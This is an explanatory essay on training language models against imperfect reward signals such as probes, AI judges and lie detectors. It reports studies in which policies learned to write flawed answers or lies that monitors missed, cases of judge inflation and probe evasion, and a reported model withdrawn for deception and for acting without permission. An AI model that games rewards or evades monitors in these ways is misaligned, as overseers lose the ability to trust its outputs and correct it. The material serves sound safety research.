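Developers measure a discriminator's accuracy on answers that the policy writes before training, but the reward has to be accurate on the answers it writes afterwards. Training favors answers with low flaw scores, which can include flawed answers that the discriminator misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes averaging over a response or reading only its last token became easy to evade as responses grew longer during training.

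Saunders and colleagues point out that best-of-N can test a reward without training on it. If people like the selected answers less as N grows, the reward is no longer tracking what they prefer. In the paper's data, gains from selecting with the discriminator seemed to grow slightly with model size. Selecting by critiques looked less reliable, since choosing among eight answers may have been worse than choosing among four, though the results were noisy.

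A signal that passes this test may still fail in training, because best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely. Best-of-8 would pick the answer about Yafa's uncle 8% of the time. Training with the weakest penalty in the table raises that answer's probability to 91%, and best-of-N would need about 240 answers per question to match that.

### Process and outcome supervision

Saunders and colleagues hesitate to train on a discriminator even if it has good labels and generalizes well. Their reason rests on a distinction that Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) described for Ought, an organization developing an AI research assistant. Outcome supervision rewards a system for its final results, so training can produce any internal steps that lead to them. Process supervision divides the task into steps that people understand and gives feedback on each one.

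For example, to work out whether iron supplements would help someone, a process-based system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard those that are irrelevant or likely to be biased, and summarize the rest. People can demonstrate or correct each step. An outcome-based system would learn only from how good its final answers turned out to be.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two main arguments for process supervision. The first is that outcomes are often unavailable for the tasks where help is most needed, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. The second is that training on outcomes will eventually lead a very capable system to corrupt the measurement if that is an easier way to score well than doing the task.

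They also acknowledge a strong incentive to train the whole system end to end. Doing so nearly always improves the result on any single measure, and in computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems displaced more structured ones. But after that kind of training, the parts no longer have separate meanings that people can check. One reader of the Ought post didn't see why the people running a process-based system would resist the pressure to optimize it for results. Another suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome well.

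Training on a discriminator's score is close to outcome supervision, since the score applies to the finished answer and gives no feedback on the steps. But real outcomes are attractive mainly because anyone can check them, as when comparing a weather forecast with the weather. A low flaw score on a research proposal only predicts that the proposal is sound. Saunders and colleagues worry that developers who rely on outcomes will be tempted to accept such substitutes when real outcomes are expensive or slow to observe, even though they would have very little insight into how the resulting systems will generalize. They therefore want to start improving process-based methods now, even if those don't yet work as well.

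### Rewards from a model's own activations

Some of the best evidence that an unexplained score can work as a reward comes from research on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire trained Google's Gemma 3 12B with rewards from probes that read a frozen copy of the same model. The related work section of *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several other groups that have drawn rewards from a model's internal activity.

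The probes' labels came from fact-checking long answers that Gemma wrote to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. The larger model Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and looked each one up on the web twice. If the two verdicts differed, the claim counted as undecided. Of almost 5 million claims, 65.5% had support and 22.9% did not.

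Gemma then received each unsupported claim again, with a note that a grader had flagged it, and could keep, retract or correct the claim. Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. Before training, 69.4% of the retractions and 14.7% of the corrections succeeded.

The trained model wrote that in 2005 the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signaling business. It then retracted the claim, saying it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in that year and recommending checking the source. Gemini accepted the retraction because the decision came in 2019. A successful correction would have had to replace the mistake with accurate information.

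The researchers trained four probes on this material:

- **Localization** marks where each claim begins and ends.
- **Classification** estimates the probability that a claim is unsupported.
- **Retraction** predicts whether Gemini would accept a retraction.
- **Correction** predicts whether Gemini would accept a correction.

During reinforcement learning, the policy answered questions, and the first two probes flagged claims with at least a 0.7 probability of being unsupported. For each flagged claim used in training, the policy wrote 32 responses. The original Gemma checked their form, and the other two probes supplied the rest of the reward:

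| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Vague, or mentions the fact-checking setup | 0 |
| Keeps the claim, or does not do what it announced | 0 |
| Retraction | 0.65 × (probe's probability of success − λ), with the difference limited to 0.1–0.95 |
| Correction | Probe's probability of success, limited to 0.1–0.95, or to 0.1–0.65 if it is not specific enough |

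The adjustment λ rises when more than 40% of responses are retractions and falls when fewer are, which stops the policy from always choosing the easier option. If λ is 0.1 and a retraction has a 0.9 probability of success, the reward for retracting is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. The policy then does better to attempt a correction if it can write a specific one that the probe gives more than a 52% chance of success.

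The reward also included a KL penalty, but the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 192 steps. Training ran for 360 steps, so after step 192 the penalty measured drift from a partly trained model.

### Where the 58% comes from

The reported reduction in hallucinations is 58%, as measured by Gemini. Only 10 percentage points of that come from the trained policy writing better answers by itself, with about 15.8 unsupported claims per answer, down from 17.5 before training.

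The rest depends on running the probes while the policy writes. When they flag a claim, the policy writes 32 responses, the probes help select one, and the system inserts it into the answer. These insertions make the remaining text more accurate, which accounts for 35 points. They also resolve some of the flagged claims, which accounts for 13 points after subtracting the correct claims they make wrong.

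The untrained Gemma, with the same flags and insertions but only one response per claim, reduced hallucinations by about 31%. Choosing among 32 responses instead of taking the first added little, so training accounts for most of the remaining 27 points. The trained policy made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't reduce hallucinations by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

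As a side effect of the reward, Gemma stopped standing by correct claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. It kept 29–43% of these claims before training, depending on the run, and almost none afterward. Keeping a claim earned no reward, so Gemma learned to retract or change whatever the probes flagged. This did limited harm because at least 85% of the flags were right. If only 47% had been right, as in the earlier review example, more than half of the flagged claims would have been correct, and Gemma would have retracted or changed almost all of them.

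In an earlier version of the experiment, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's written grades of its own responses as the reward. This training made the policy hallucinate more, which they attribute to Gemma judging the responses poorly. They did not repeat the run with the final setup because it was too expensive. The probes had some advantage in this comparison because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's verdicts, while Gemma wrote its grades without that training.

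### A costly check made cheap

Each of these probes imitates a check that someone can run. Gemini can look up the Siemens case, but running such searches for every response during training would be expensive. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees alone, while the probes cost $3,818. The $3,818 excludes the labels used to train the probes, which would add a one-time cost of nearly $60,000 at the same price per search.

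The experiment therefore shows that probes can make a resource-intensive check practical to use in training, but not that training is safe when there is no check to imitate. Without Gemini's searches, the researchers would have had no labels for their probes and couldn't have measured the classification probe's performance (an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out claims). They also might never have noticed that training on Gemma's own grades made the policy worse. Agarwal and colleagues had a similar advantage when they trained their solver and auditor, because running a program showed whether the auditor was right.

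The result also depends on Gemini's accuracy, since Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the trained policy. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand. But if web searches consistently seemed to support a false claim, Gemini would have counted it as true in both training and evaluation, just as misled labelers accept an error that sounds confident.

To make the probes harder to evade, Prasad and colleagues ran them on the frozen copy of Gemma as it read the policy's text. The policy then couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations unless it also changed what it wrote. They conclude that learning to fix errors was easier for the policy than evading the probes, but say this could change with more training.

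*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a different safeguard, continually refitting the probes as the policy changes. Training with these probes as the only alignment signal, alongside a KL penalty, raised a model's score on the honesty benchmark MASK and left the model as useful as before. But refitting a probe to detect flaws requires examples with known ground truth, and an overseer has none for flaws that nobody can check.

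## How training against an uncheckable signal goes wrong

Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers are flawed, and that the discriminator flags 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes 720 sound ones and 40 flawed ones, so about 5% of the accepted answers are flawed. This discriminator would be useful to an overseer who only discarded flagged answers. Training the policy on its verdicts can work much worse, because training compares answers to the same question.

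Two very different policies fit these figures. A uniform policy is equally reliable on every question. An uneven policy gets four fifths of the questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, because they are too hard for it. On the hard questions, one wrong answer in five has the kind of flaw that the discriminator misses. Now train each policy until it writes only answers that pass, with no preference among those:

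| | Either policy before training | Uniform policy afterward | Uneven policy afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Flawed answers | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Share of flaws the discriminator catches | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The uniform policy can write a sound answer to any question, and after training it mostly does. The uneven policy can't do this for hard questions, so it can earn more reward on them only by writing flaws that go undetected. The share of its answers with an undetected flaw rises from 4% to 20%, and training removes none of its flaws.

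If answers with missed flaws score even slightly better than sound answers, as the one about Yafa's uncle did, the uniform policy will also drift toward them. None of this requires the policy to intend to deceive, or even to represent the discriminator.

### What a falling flag rate shows

Let q be the share of answers that are flawed, t the share of flawed answers that the discriminator flags, and f the share of sound answers that it flags. Then

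$$\text{flag rate} = q\,t + (1 - q)\,f$$

The overseer observes the flag rate but none of the three quantities that produce it. If the rate drops from 24% to 17% during training, any of these could have happened:

| | Flawed answers | Flaws caught | False alarms | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Half of the flaws disappeared | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% |
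| Flaws became harder to detect | 20% | 45% | 10% | 17% |
| Flaws became more common and much harder to detect | 30% | 33% | 10% | 17% |

The earlier method of estimating a flaw rate from a flag rate doesn't help here, because reviewers can't remeasure t and f without knowing which answers are flawed.

Critiques would let people track whether the flaws a critic detects get fixed, though not reveal flaws it never detects. If the critique of a cricket tournament summary is that it omits the winner, a person can check whether later summaries name the winner. If they don't, and the critique has stopped appearing anyway, the policy has learned to avoid the critique without fixing the flaw. With only scores, a person can see that an old answer scored 0.9 and a new one scored 0.1, but doesn't know what to compare in them.

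### The curves of over-optimization

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975 in writing about British monetary policy. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure."

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human grades would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human graders. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

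Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score, set to 0 at the start, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α governs the early gains and β the later losses, and both depend on the reward model. (This β is not the penalty weight from the reward objective.) Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The policy has lost everything it gained by twice the peak distance for best-of-N, and by 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could move further before quality fell.

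Random error in the small models can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real, so true quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps scoring them higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

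The small models' scores kept rising after the gold model's scores had peaked, so a developer without the gold model would have seen no warning. A KL penalty helped only as much as stopping early, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

More labels do help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true quality from M comparisons and a KL budget of K:

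$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape fitted the gains closely (R² of 97–99%). Once data is the limit, doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, for instance 100 million instead of 100. Letting the policy move further than the data supports only risks over-optimization.

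With no comparisons at all, the limit is zero. That limit doesn't quite apply to an overseer of uncheckable answers, because the theory assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. The overseer is counting on labels for checkable answers to carry over to uncheckable ones, and these curves don't measure how likely that is. The gold model could also grade any answer by its own standard. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the errors that arise when labelers prefer answers that only appear to be what they want.

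### Judges that see no reference answer

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, provides a real case of a flag rate that fell while the answers stayed just as wrong. The experiment used school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K:

1. The model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model judged each answer without seeing the correct one.
3. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) made accepted answers more likely than rejected answers to the same question.
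4. The loop ran a second time with the updated model.

DPO learns directly from pairs of answers, with no separate reward model, but it can still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of a gold score.

Zhou compared the answers with the known solutions, which neither the policy nor the judge ever saw. The last row comes from one of three runs, and the other results after training are averages over all three:

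| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Correct answers | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The share of answers the judge rejected fell from 28% to 6%, which would look like a large improvement to anyone without the solutions. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not diverge from actual accuracy, which rose by about 3 percentage points. The problem therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method.

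The policy resembled the uneven one above. Zhou kept its accuracy low by having it answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, so on most questions it had few correct answers to move toward. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, which was 79% here. When the policy could reason at length, it was right 83.6% of the time before training, and the acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by only 8.6 percentage points after training. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where the policy started at 89%, training didn't inflate the judge's verdicts.

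#### Larger and more varied judges

An obvious defense is to use a stronger judge, or several from different companies. Zhou gave the answers from before and after training to other models:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

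The policy had trained against only Qwen3-4B among these judges, yet its new mistakes got past all of them more often. Zhou's explanation is that a judge looking at a finished answer responds mostly to how plausible it seems, and different models rate the same things as plausible. The three judges in the last row unanimously accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent.

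Training the policy with the three-judge panel as the reward raised the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. A single judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers.

#### Committing to an answer first

The fix that worked was making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but it now accepted only 1.2% of the wrong ones. If a judge settles on its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets such problems wrong itself. Qwen3-4B got about 7% of these problems wrong when it solved them unaided.

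Zhou also took the training reward from a version of this judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problem and on answers that a program can compare. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges pick from 16 candidate programs and measured how much more often the judge approved the picks than they passed the tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced this excess from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the excess from 59 to 64 points. A research proposal has no final answer to commit to, and Zhou leaves such open-ended tasks to future work.

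This kind of training does not always go wrong. When Gemma 3 12B was both policy and judge, the acceptance rate inflated in three of five runs, with no sign of inflation in the other two. An overseer who tests a reward in only one run could easily miss the problem.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied lies rather than mistakes and varied the training to find out when it works. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. In one example, an app's assistant has a log showing that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A response counts as deceptive only if the preceding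 text directly contradicts it.

Cundy and Gleave imagined a developer who can afford only a few careful labels. Their procedure was:

1. Take 5% of the examples, with correct labels, and train a detector that reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.
2. Run the detector on the remaining examples. A careful labeler reviews each flagged response, while cheap labelers handle the rest and prefer lies that they don't notice.
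3. Train a policy on the resulting preferences.

A fixed rule stood in for the labelers. It valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. An undetected lie then beat the truth in 73% of comparisons and a detected one in 12%. (The paper gives 5% for the latter, but its formula yields 12%.)

The researchers compared two training methods. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt and a reward model trained on the preferences scored them. With DPO, the policy learned only from the responses already in the dataset. Cundy and Gleave describe three of the resulting policies in detail:

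| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Lies among the trained policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its responses, mostly where the prompt pushed it to lie or the lie was trivial, so two of these policies lied less often than the model they started from.

#### Detector accuracy

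Under GRPO, the policies changed abruptly from mostly honest to more than 85% deceptive as the detector got worse. The switch came when the detector caught between 60% and 75% of lies (the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent).

These policies had learned which lies would pass. If a policy can't tell which lies will be caught, and the detector catches a share t of them, a lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average. This beats the 1 earned by telling the truth only if t is below one third. A policy that lied 93% of the time against a detector that caught 57% must have been writing lies that the detector tended to miss.

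A very accurate detector leaves few undetected lies in the training data, so the reward model has few examples of them to learn from. A better reward model can therefore be more dangerous. When Cundy and Gleave trained one on the exact reward values, the policy stayed deceptive until the detector caught about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% with the ordinary reward model.

#### Exploration and KL strength

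DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector accuracies, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave think this is because DPO doesn't let the policy try out responses and find which ones pass. Zhou's policies also trained with DPO and learned to exploit the judge, but in each round they wrote their own candidate answers and got new verdicts. So the fixed set of responses, rather than DPO itself, probably protected the policies in the lie-detector study.

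The strength of the KL penalty mattered much more when the detector caught about 70% of lies than when it caught about 90%. With the 70% detector, a strong penalty brought the deception rate close to zero, while a weak one led to policies that wrote undetected lies about 90% of the time. With the weakest penalty, every response followed a template beginning with "Responding with caution".

Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a training method with little exploration, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labeling. They doubt that the strong penalty is practical for the largest models, since developers now train reasoning models with very weak penalties. Larger models might also learn to evade the detector from fewer examples, though policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters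 showed no clear trend.

#### When nobody reviews the flags

In the main experiment, a careful labeler made the final judgment on every flagged response. No labeler can do this when flaws are uncheckable, so a smaller experiment in the appendix is more relevant. In that experiment, every flag lowered the reward to −1, whether or not the response was a lie.

The results were similar over most of the range, and policies were mostly honest when the detector caught 80–90% of lies. Above 90%, deception increased again, and one policy trained at 95% lied much more than the rest. The researchers had raised the catch rate by lowering the detector's threshold, which also produced more false alarms. They suggest that the false alarms taught the reward model what the detector reacts to. These preliminary results suggest that without reviewers, an overseer can't make training safer just by flagging more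 answers.

### Training against probes

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector is a probe that always read a frozen copy of the original Llama model rather than the policy being trained. Prasad and colleagues used the same arrangement to keep their hallucination probes from being easy to evade. But the GRPO policies evaded Cundy and Gleave's detector just by changing their wording, so using a frozen copy is not enough protection.

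The hallucination probes nevertheless kept working during training. Prasad and colleagues found that the probes chose equally good retractions and corrections whether they read the frozen model or the trained one, and Gemini's independent grades improved over training as well. The flagging probes caught only about 56% of unsupported claims in the final test, so high accuracy can't be the reason. A better explanation is that the policy gained nothing by avoiding a flag, since its reward depended on how it handled the flagged claims. In the lie-detector study, by contrast, an undetected lie received twice the reward of a truthful answer.

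Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reported an earlier success in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe to recognize flattery of the user's opinions and subtracted its score from an ordinary reward. They then measured how much a model's feedback on 300 poems depended on whether the user claimed to like them. When they picked the highest-reward response out of N, raising N to 32 increased this dependence under the ordinary reward and reduced it under the adjusted one. But they didn't train a policy on the adjusted reward, which could have put far more pressure on the probe.

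People disagree about whether developers should attempt this kind of training at all. The forum post *training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* says developers should be able to explain why the features the probe relies on would withstand optimization much better than the misbehavior would, and predicts that they almost never can. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* considers the objection that such training also spoils the probe as an independent test, which is a reason to keep some detectors out of training.

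### From lies to flaws

The selection effect carries over directly, since it depends only on which outputs earn reward. Detection may carry over less well. In DolusChat, the prompt contains the text that contradicts the lie, and the model can represent the contradiction. A policy that designs a bad experiment may have no representation of what is wrong with it, in which case a probe can't detect the flaw.

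The lie detector was also much more accurate than GPT-5.5 was at judging proofs. It caught about 91% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%, while GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of invalid proofs and 21% of valid ones in Kong and colleagues' tests. The danger zone for lies, a detection rate below 60–75%, may not be the same for flaws, but a discriminator for flaws would start much closer to it.

The simulated labelers preferred undetected lies to the truth, but a discriminator need not reward a missed flaw more than a sound answer. A policy that can write sound answers therefore has less to gain from evading detection. On questions it can't answer soundly, an answer with an undetected flaw still gets the highest reward.

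The conditions under which training worked are not equally available to an overseer who can't check the answers:

| Condition | Evidence for it | If nobody can check the answers |
|---|---|---|
| The signal catches nearly all bad answers | GRPO with the best lie detectors | The overseer can't measure the catch rate, or notice when it drops |
| The policy can already write good answers | Zhou's policy when it could reason; TruthfulQA | Doubtful on the hardest questions |
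| The judge commits to its own answer first | Zhou's mathematics problems | Works only if the judge can solve the problem and a program can compare answers |
| Avoiding a flag earns nothing | The hallucination probes | Possible, but something still has to grade the repairs |
| The policy learns from a fixed set of responses | DPO on DolusChat | Available |
| The policy stays close to a trusted starting model | GRPO with a strong KL penalty | Available, if there is reason to trust the starting model |

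The last two are the only ones an overseer can simply impose. Both work by limiting how far training can change the policy, so they also limit how much the policy can improve.

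## Selecting and validating with the signal instead of training on it

An overseer can also leave the flaw score out of training and use it only to choose among several answers to a question or among several finished models. Neither use changes the policy's weights, so the policy can't learn what the discriminator misses.

### How hard each use pushes on the score

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the policy wrote unaided. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers use to penalize drift during training, also measures how far the selected answers differ from the policy's ordinary ones:

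$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

To see why, rank all the policy's possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sampled answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, while the best of N has density Nu^(N−1). The divergence is the average of ln(Nu^(N−1)) over selected answers, which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. If answers can tie, this formula gives an upper limit.

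In the invented example about Yafa, where the discriminator gives its best score to a rare wrong answer, selection would have these results:

| N | Divergence (upper limit) | Her father (correct) | Her mother | Her uncle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 91% | 2% | 8% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 53% | 0% | 47% |

Training the same policy with the weakest penalty produced a divergence of 4.0 and left only 9% of its answers correct. When one answer is selected from N per question, the divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so even the 60,000 answers in Gao and colleagues' largest test give a divergence of only about 10.

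Small-N selection is mild, but it can still do harm on questions the policy can't answer. If every answer to a hard question is flawed and the discriminator misses one flaw in five, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight answers will pass. The overseer then gets an unflagged flawed answer, whereas a single draw would usually have been flagged.

Choosing among finished models also limits how much a test can change the outcome. If a share p of the candidates pass and the overseer picks one of those at random, no outcome becomes more than 1/p times as likely as under a random pick from all the candidates. Training has no such limit, because it applies the score at every update and each update builds on the last.

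### Discarding models that fail

Matt MacDermott (2025) used a numerical example to argue that validating with a detector is very different from training against it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 overview of the wider debate, discusses his argument. In his example, developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to the weights can turn a misaligned model that fails the test into one that passes.

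For flaw judgments, the candidates could be 100 training recipes, each a particular choice of data, rewards and settings. Suppose that 10 of them produce a reliable policy, one that rarely writes flawed answers. The overseer runs the discriminator on each finished policy's answers and passes the policy if few get flagged. With MacDermott's numbers:

| | Reliable policies that pass | Unreliable policies that pass | Chance that a passing policy is reliable |
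|---|---|---|---|
| Score kept out of training | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 50% |
| Every recipe trains on the score until its policy passes | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% |

With the score kept out of training, 18% of policies pass, so the overseer needs 5.6 attempts on average.

MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, the first person to come along can have a chatbot translate it, so a correct translation is almost no evidence that they speak French.

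The 10% follows from the assumption about tiny changes. That assumption fits Zhou's policy well, since the policy learned to convince the judge without getting more answers right, but it doesn't fit the policy Cundy and Gleave trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies, which ended up lying less than the model it started from.

A discriminator can be much more accurate at testing whole policies than at judging single answers. The discriminator that flags 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones will flag 17% of answers from a policy with 10% flawed answers, and 31% from a policy with 30%. If the overseer tests 200 answers from each policy and passes any policy with fewer than 24% flagged, chance alone will rarely cause a mistake. But if the discriminator catches only 45% of the worse policy's flawed answers, that policy's flag rate will be about 20% and it will usually pass, and testing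 more answers would make it even more likely to pass.

### Weaker tests and related candidates

Good recipes may be rarer and tests worse, and MacDermott accepts that validation would then achieve little. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. He suggests that several independent detectors could together work as well as one very good detector.

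Combining weak detectors requires training many models, however. Suppose 1% of models are good, and each detector passes 60% of good models and 30% of bad ones. A model that passes seven independent detectors then has a 56% chance of being good, but the overseer would need to train about 2,000 models to find one that passes all seven.

Candidates also tend to succeed or fail together, because the same people develop the recipes from the same ideas and often the same base model. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every recipe works and a 90% chance that none does. A pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance that the model is good. But each failure makes it less likely that any recipe works. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is good is 10%. If the first two fail and the third passes, the chance that the third is good is about 1%.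 An overseer who keeps trying until a model passes and ignores the earlier failures will greatly overestimate the chance that this model is good.

In practice, successive candidates can be related. OpenAI recently scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and more prone to go ahead without permission. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). Holding back the failed model is validation in MacDermott's sense, but a next candidate trained from the same base model won't be an independent draw.

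### Which signals belong in training

A published reply to MacDermott argues that some signals do more good in training than in reserve. It starts from Bayes' rule. With A for a good model and T for passing the test, the odds that a passing model is good are

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\neg A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

Training on the test can ruin the first factor on the right, because bad models learn to pass. But it may also improve the second by producing more good models. In MacDermott's example, suppose training on the score makes every policy pass but raises the share of reliable ones from 10% to 60%. The test no longer separates reliable policies from unreliable ones, but the overseer has a 60% chance of getting a reliable policy, compared with 50% under validation. If the share rises only to 30%, validation is better, provided the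 overseer can do enough runs to find a policy that passes. With two runs, the chance that at least one passes is only 33%.

The reply suggests that training on a signal early, before a model is capable enough to game it, might instill good tendencies that last. It also proposes using good tests on disposable runs to learn which training recipes are bad, rather than discarding one failed model after another. The reply offers arguments about what could happen but no experiments.

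*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, another forum post, expresses the choice as a condition that developers could try to check. It concerns scheming models, which pursue their own aims while hiding this from their developers, but its calculation also applies to flaws. Suppose the policy a developer might get has a 30% chance of being reliable, a 60% chance of being unreliable in ways the discriminator detects, and a 10% chance of being unreliable in ways it misses. If training eliminates the detectable kind and favors neither of the others, the chance of a reliable policy rises to 75%, but the chance of the worst outcome, an undetectably unreliable policy, also rises to 25%.

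Let R be the factor by which training raises the ratio of reliable to undetectably unreliable policies. The chance of an undetectably unreliable policy doesn't rise as long as

$$R \ge 1 + \frac{P(\text{detectably unreliable})}{P(\text{reliable})}$$

which is 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3 here. That ratio is 3 to 1 before training, so training has to raise it to 9 to 1. The more often the discriminator flags policies from different runs, the higher this threshold becomes.

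Discarding flagged policies and trying again also gives 75% and 25%, so training is better than retrying whenever R is above 1. The threshold of 3 applies to an overseer who could hold back a flagged policy and release nothing. That overseer has a 10% chance of releasing an undetectably unreliable policy, and retrying until a policy passes raises that chance to 25%.

Nobody knows R for an unexplained flaw score. The post's author admits that the framework replaces a guess about whether to train with a guess about how well training will generalize. One reader replied that companies have an incentive to claim success when the monitor they trained against shows nothing wrong. The author answered that training on examples the monitor finds can still make sense if the failures are frequent and individually minor.

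*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively suggests a compromise in which some signals, perhaps many, are used in training and others are kept for evaluation. For detecting flaws, the signals better suited to training are those people can check, such as failing software tests and confirmed critiques, since people can notice when they stop working. An unexplained score is better kept for evaluation because its failures are hard to see.

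### How a reserved detector can fail

Developers can overfit to a detector even if they keep it out of the reward, because they can keep consulting it when choosing between models. Suppose they train 20 variants of a recipe, keep the one with the lowest flag rate, train 20 variants of that one, and so on for ten rounds. Each round can make an outcome up to 20 times as likely, so ten rounds can make it up to 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, times as likely. This amounts to training on the detector, but more slowly. MacDermott says that developers use validation scores to decide what to try next and can overfit to them, but that in ordinary machine learning this is far less of a problem than overfitting to the training data. Developers avoid this kind of overfitting if they consult the detector only once, for the final decision.

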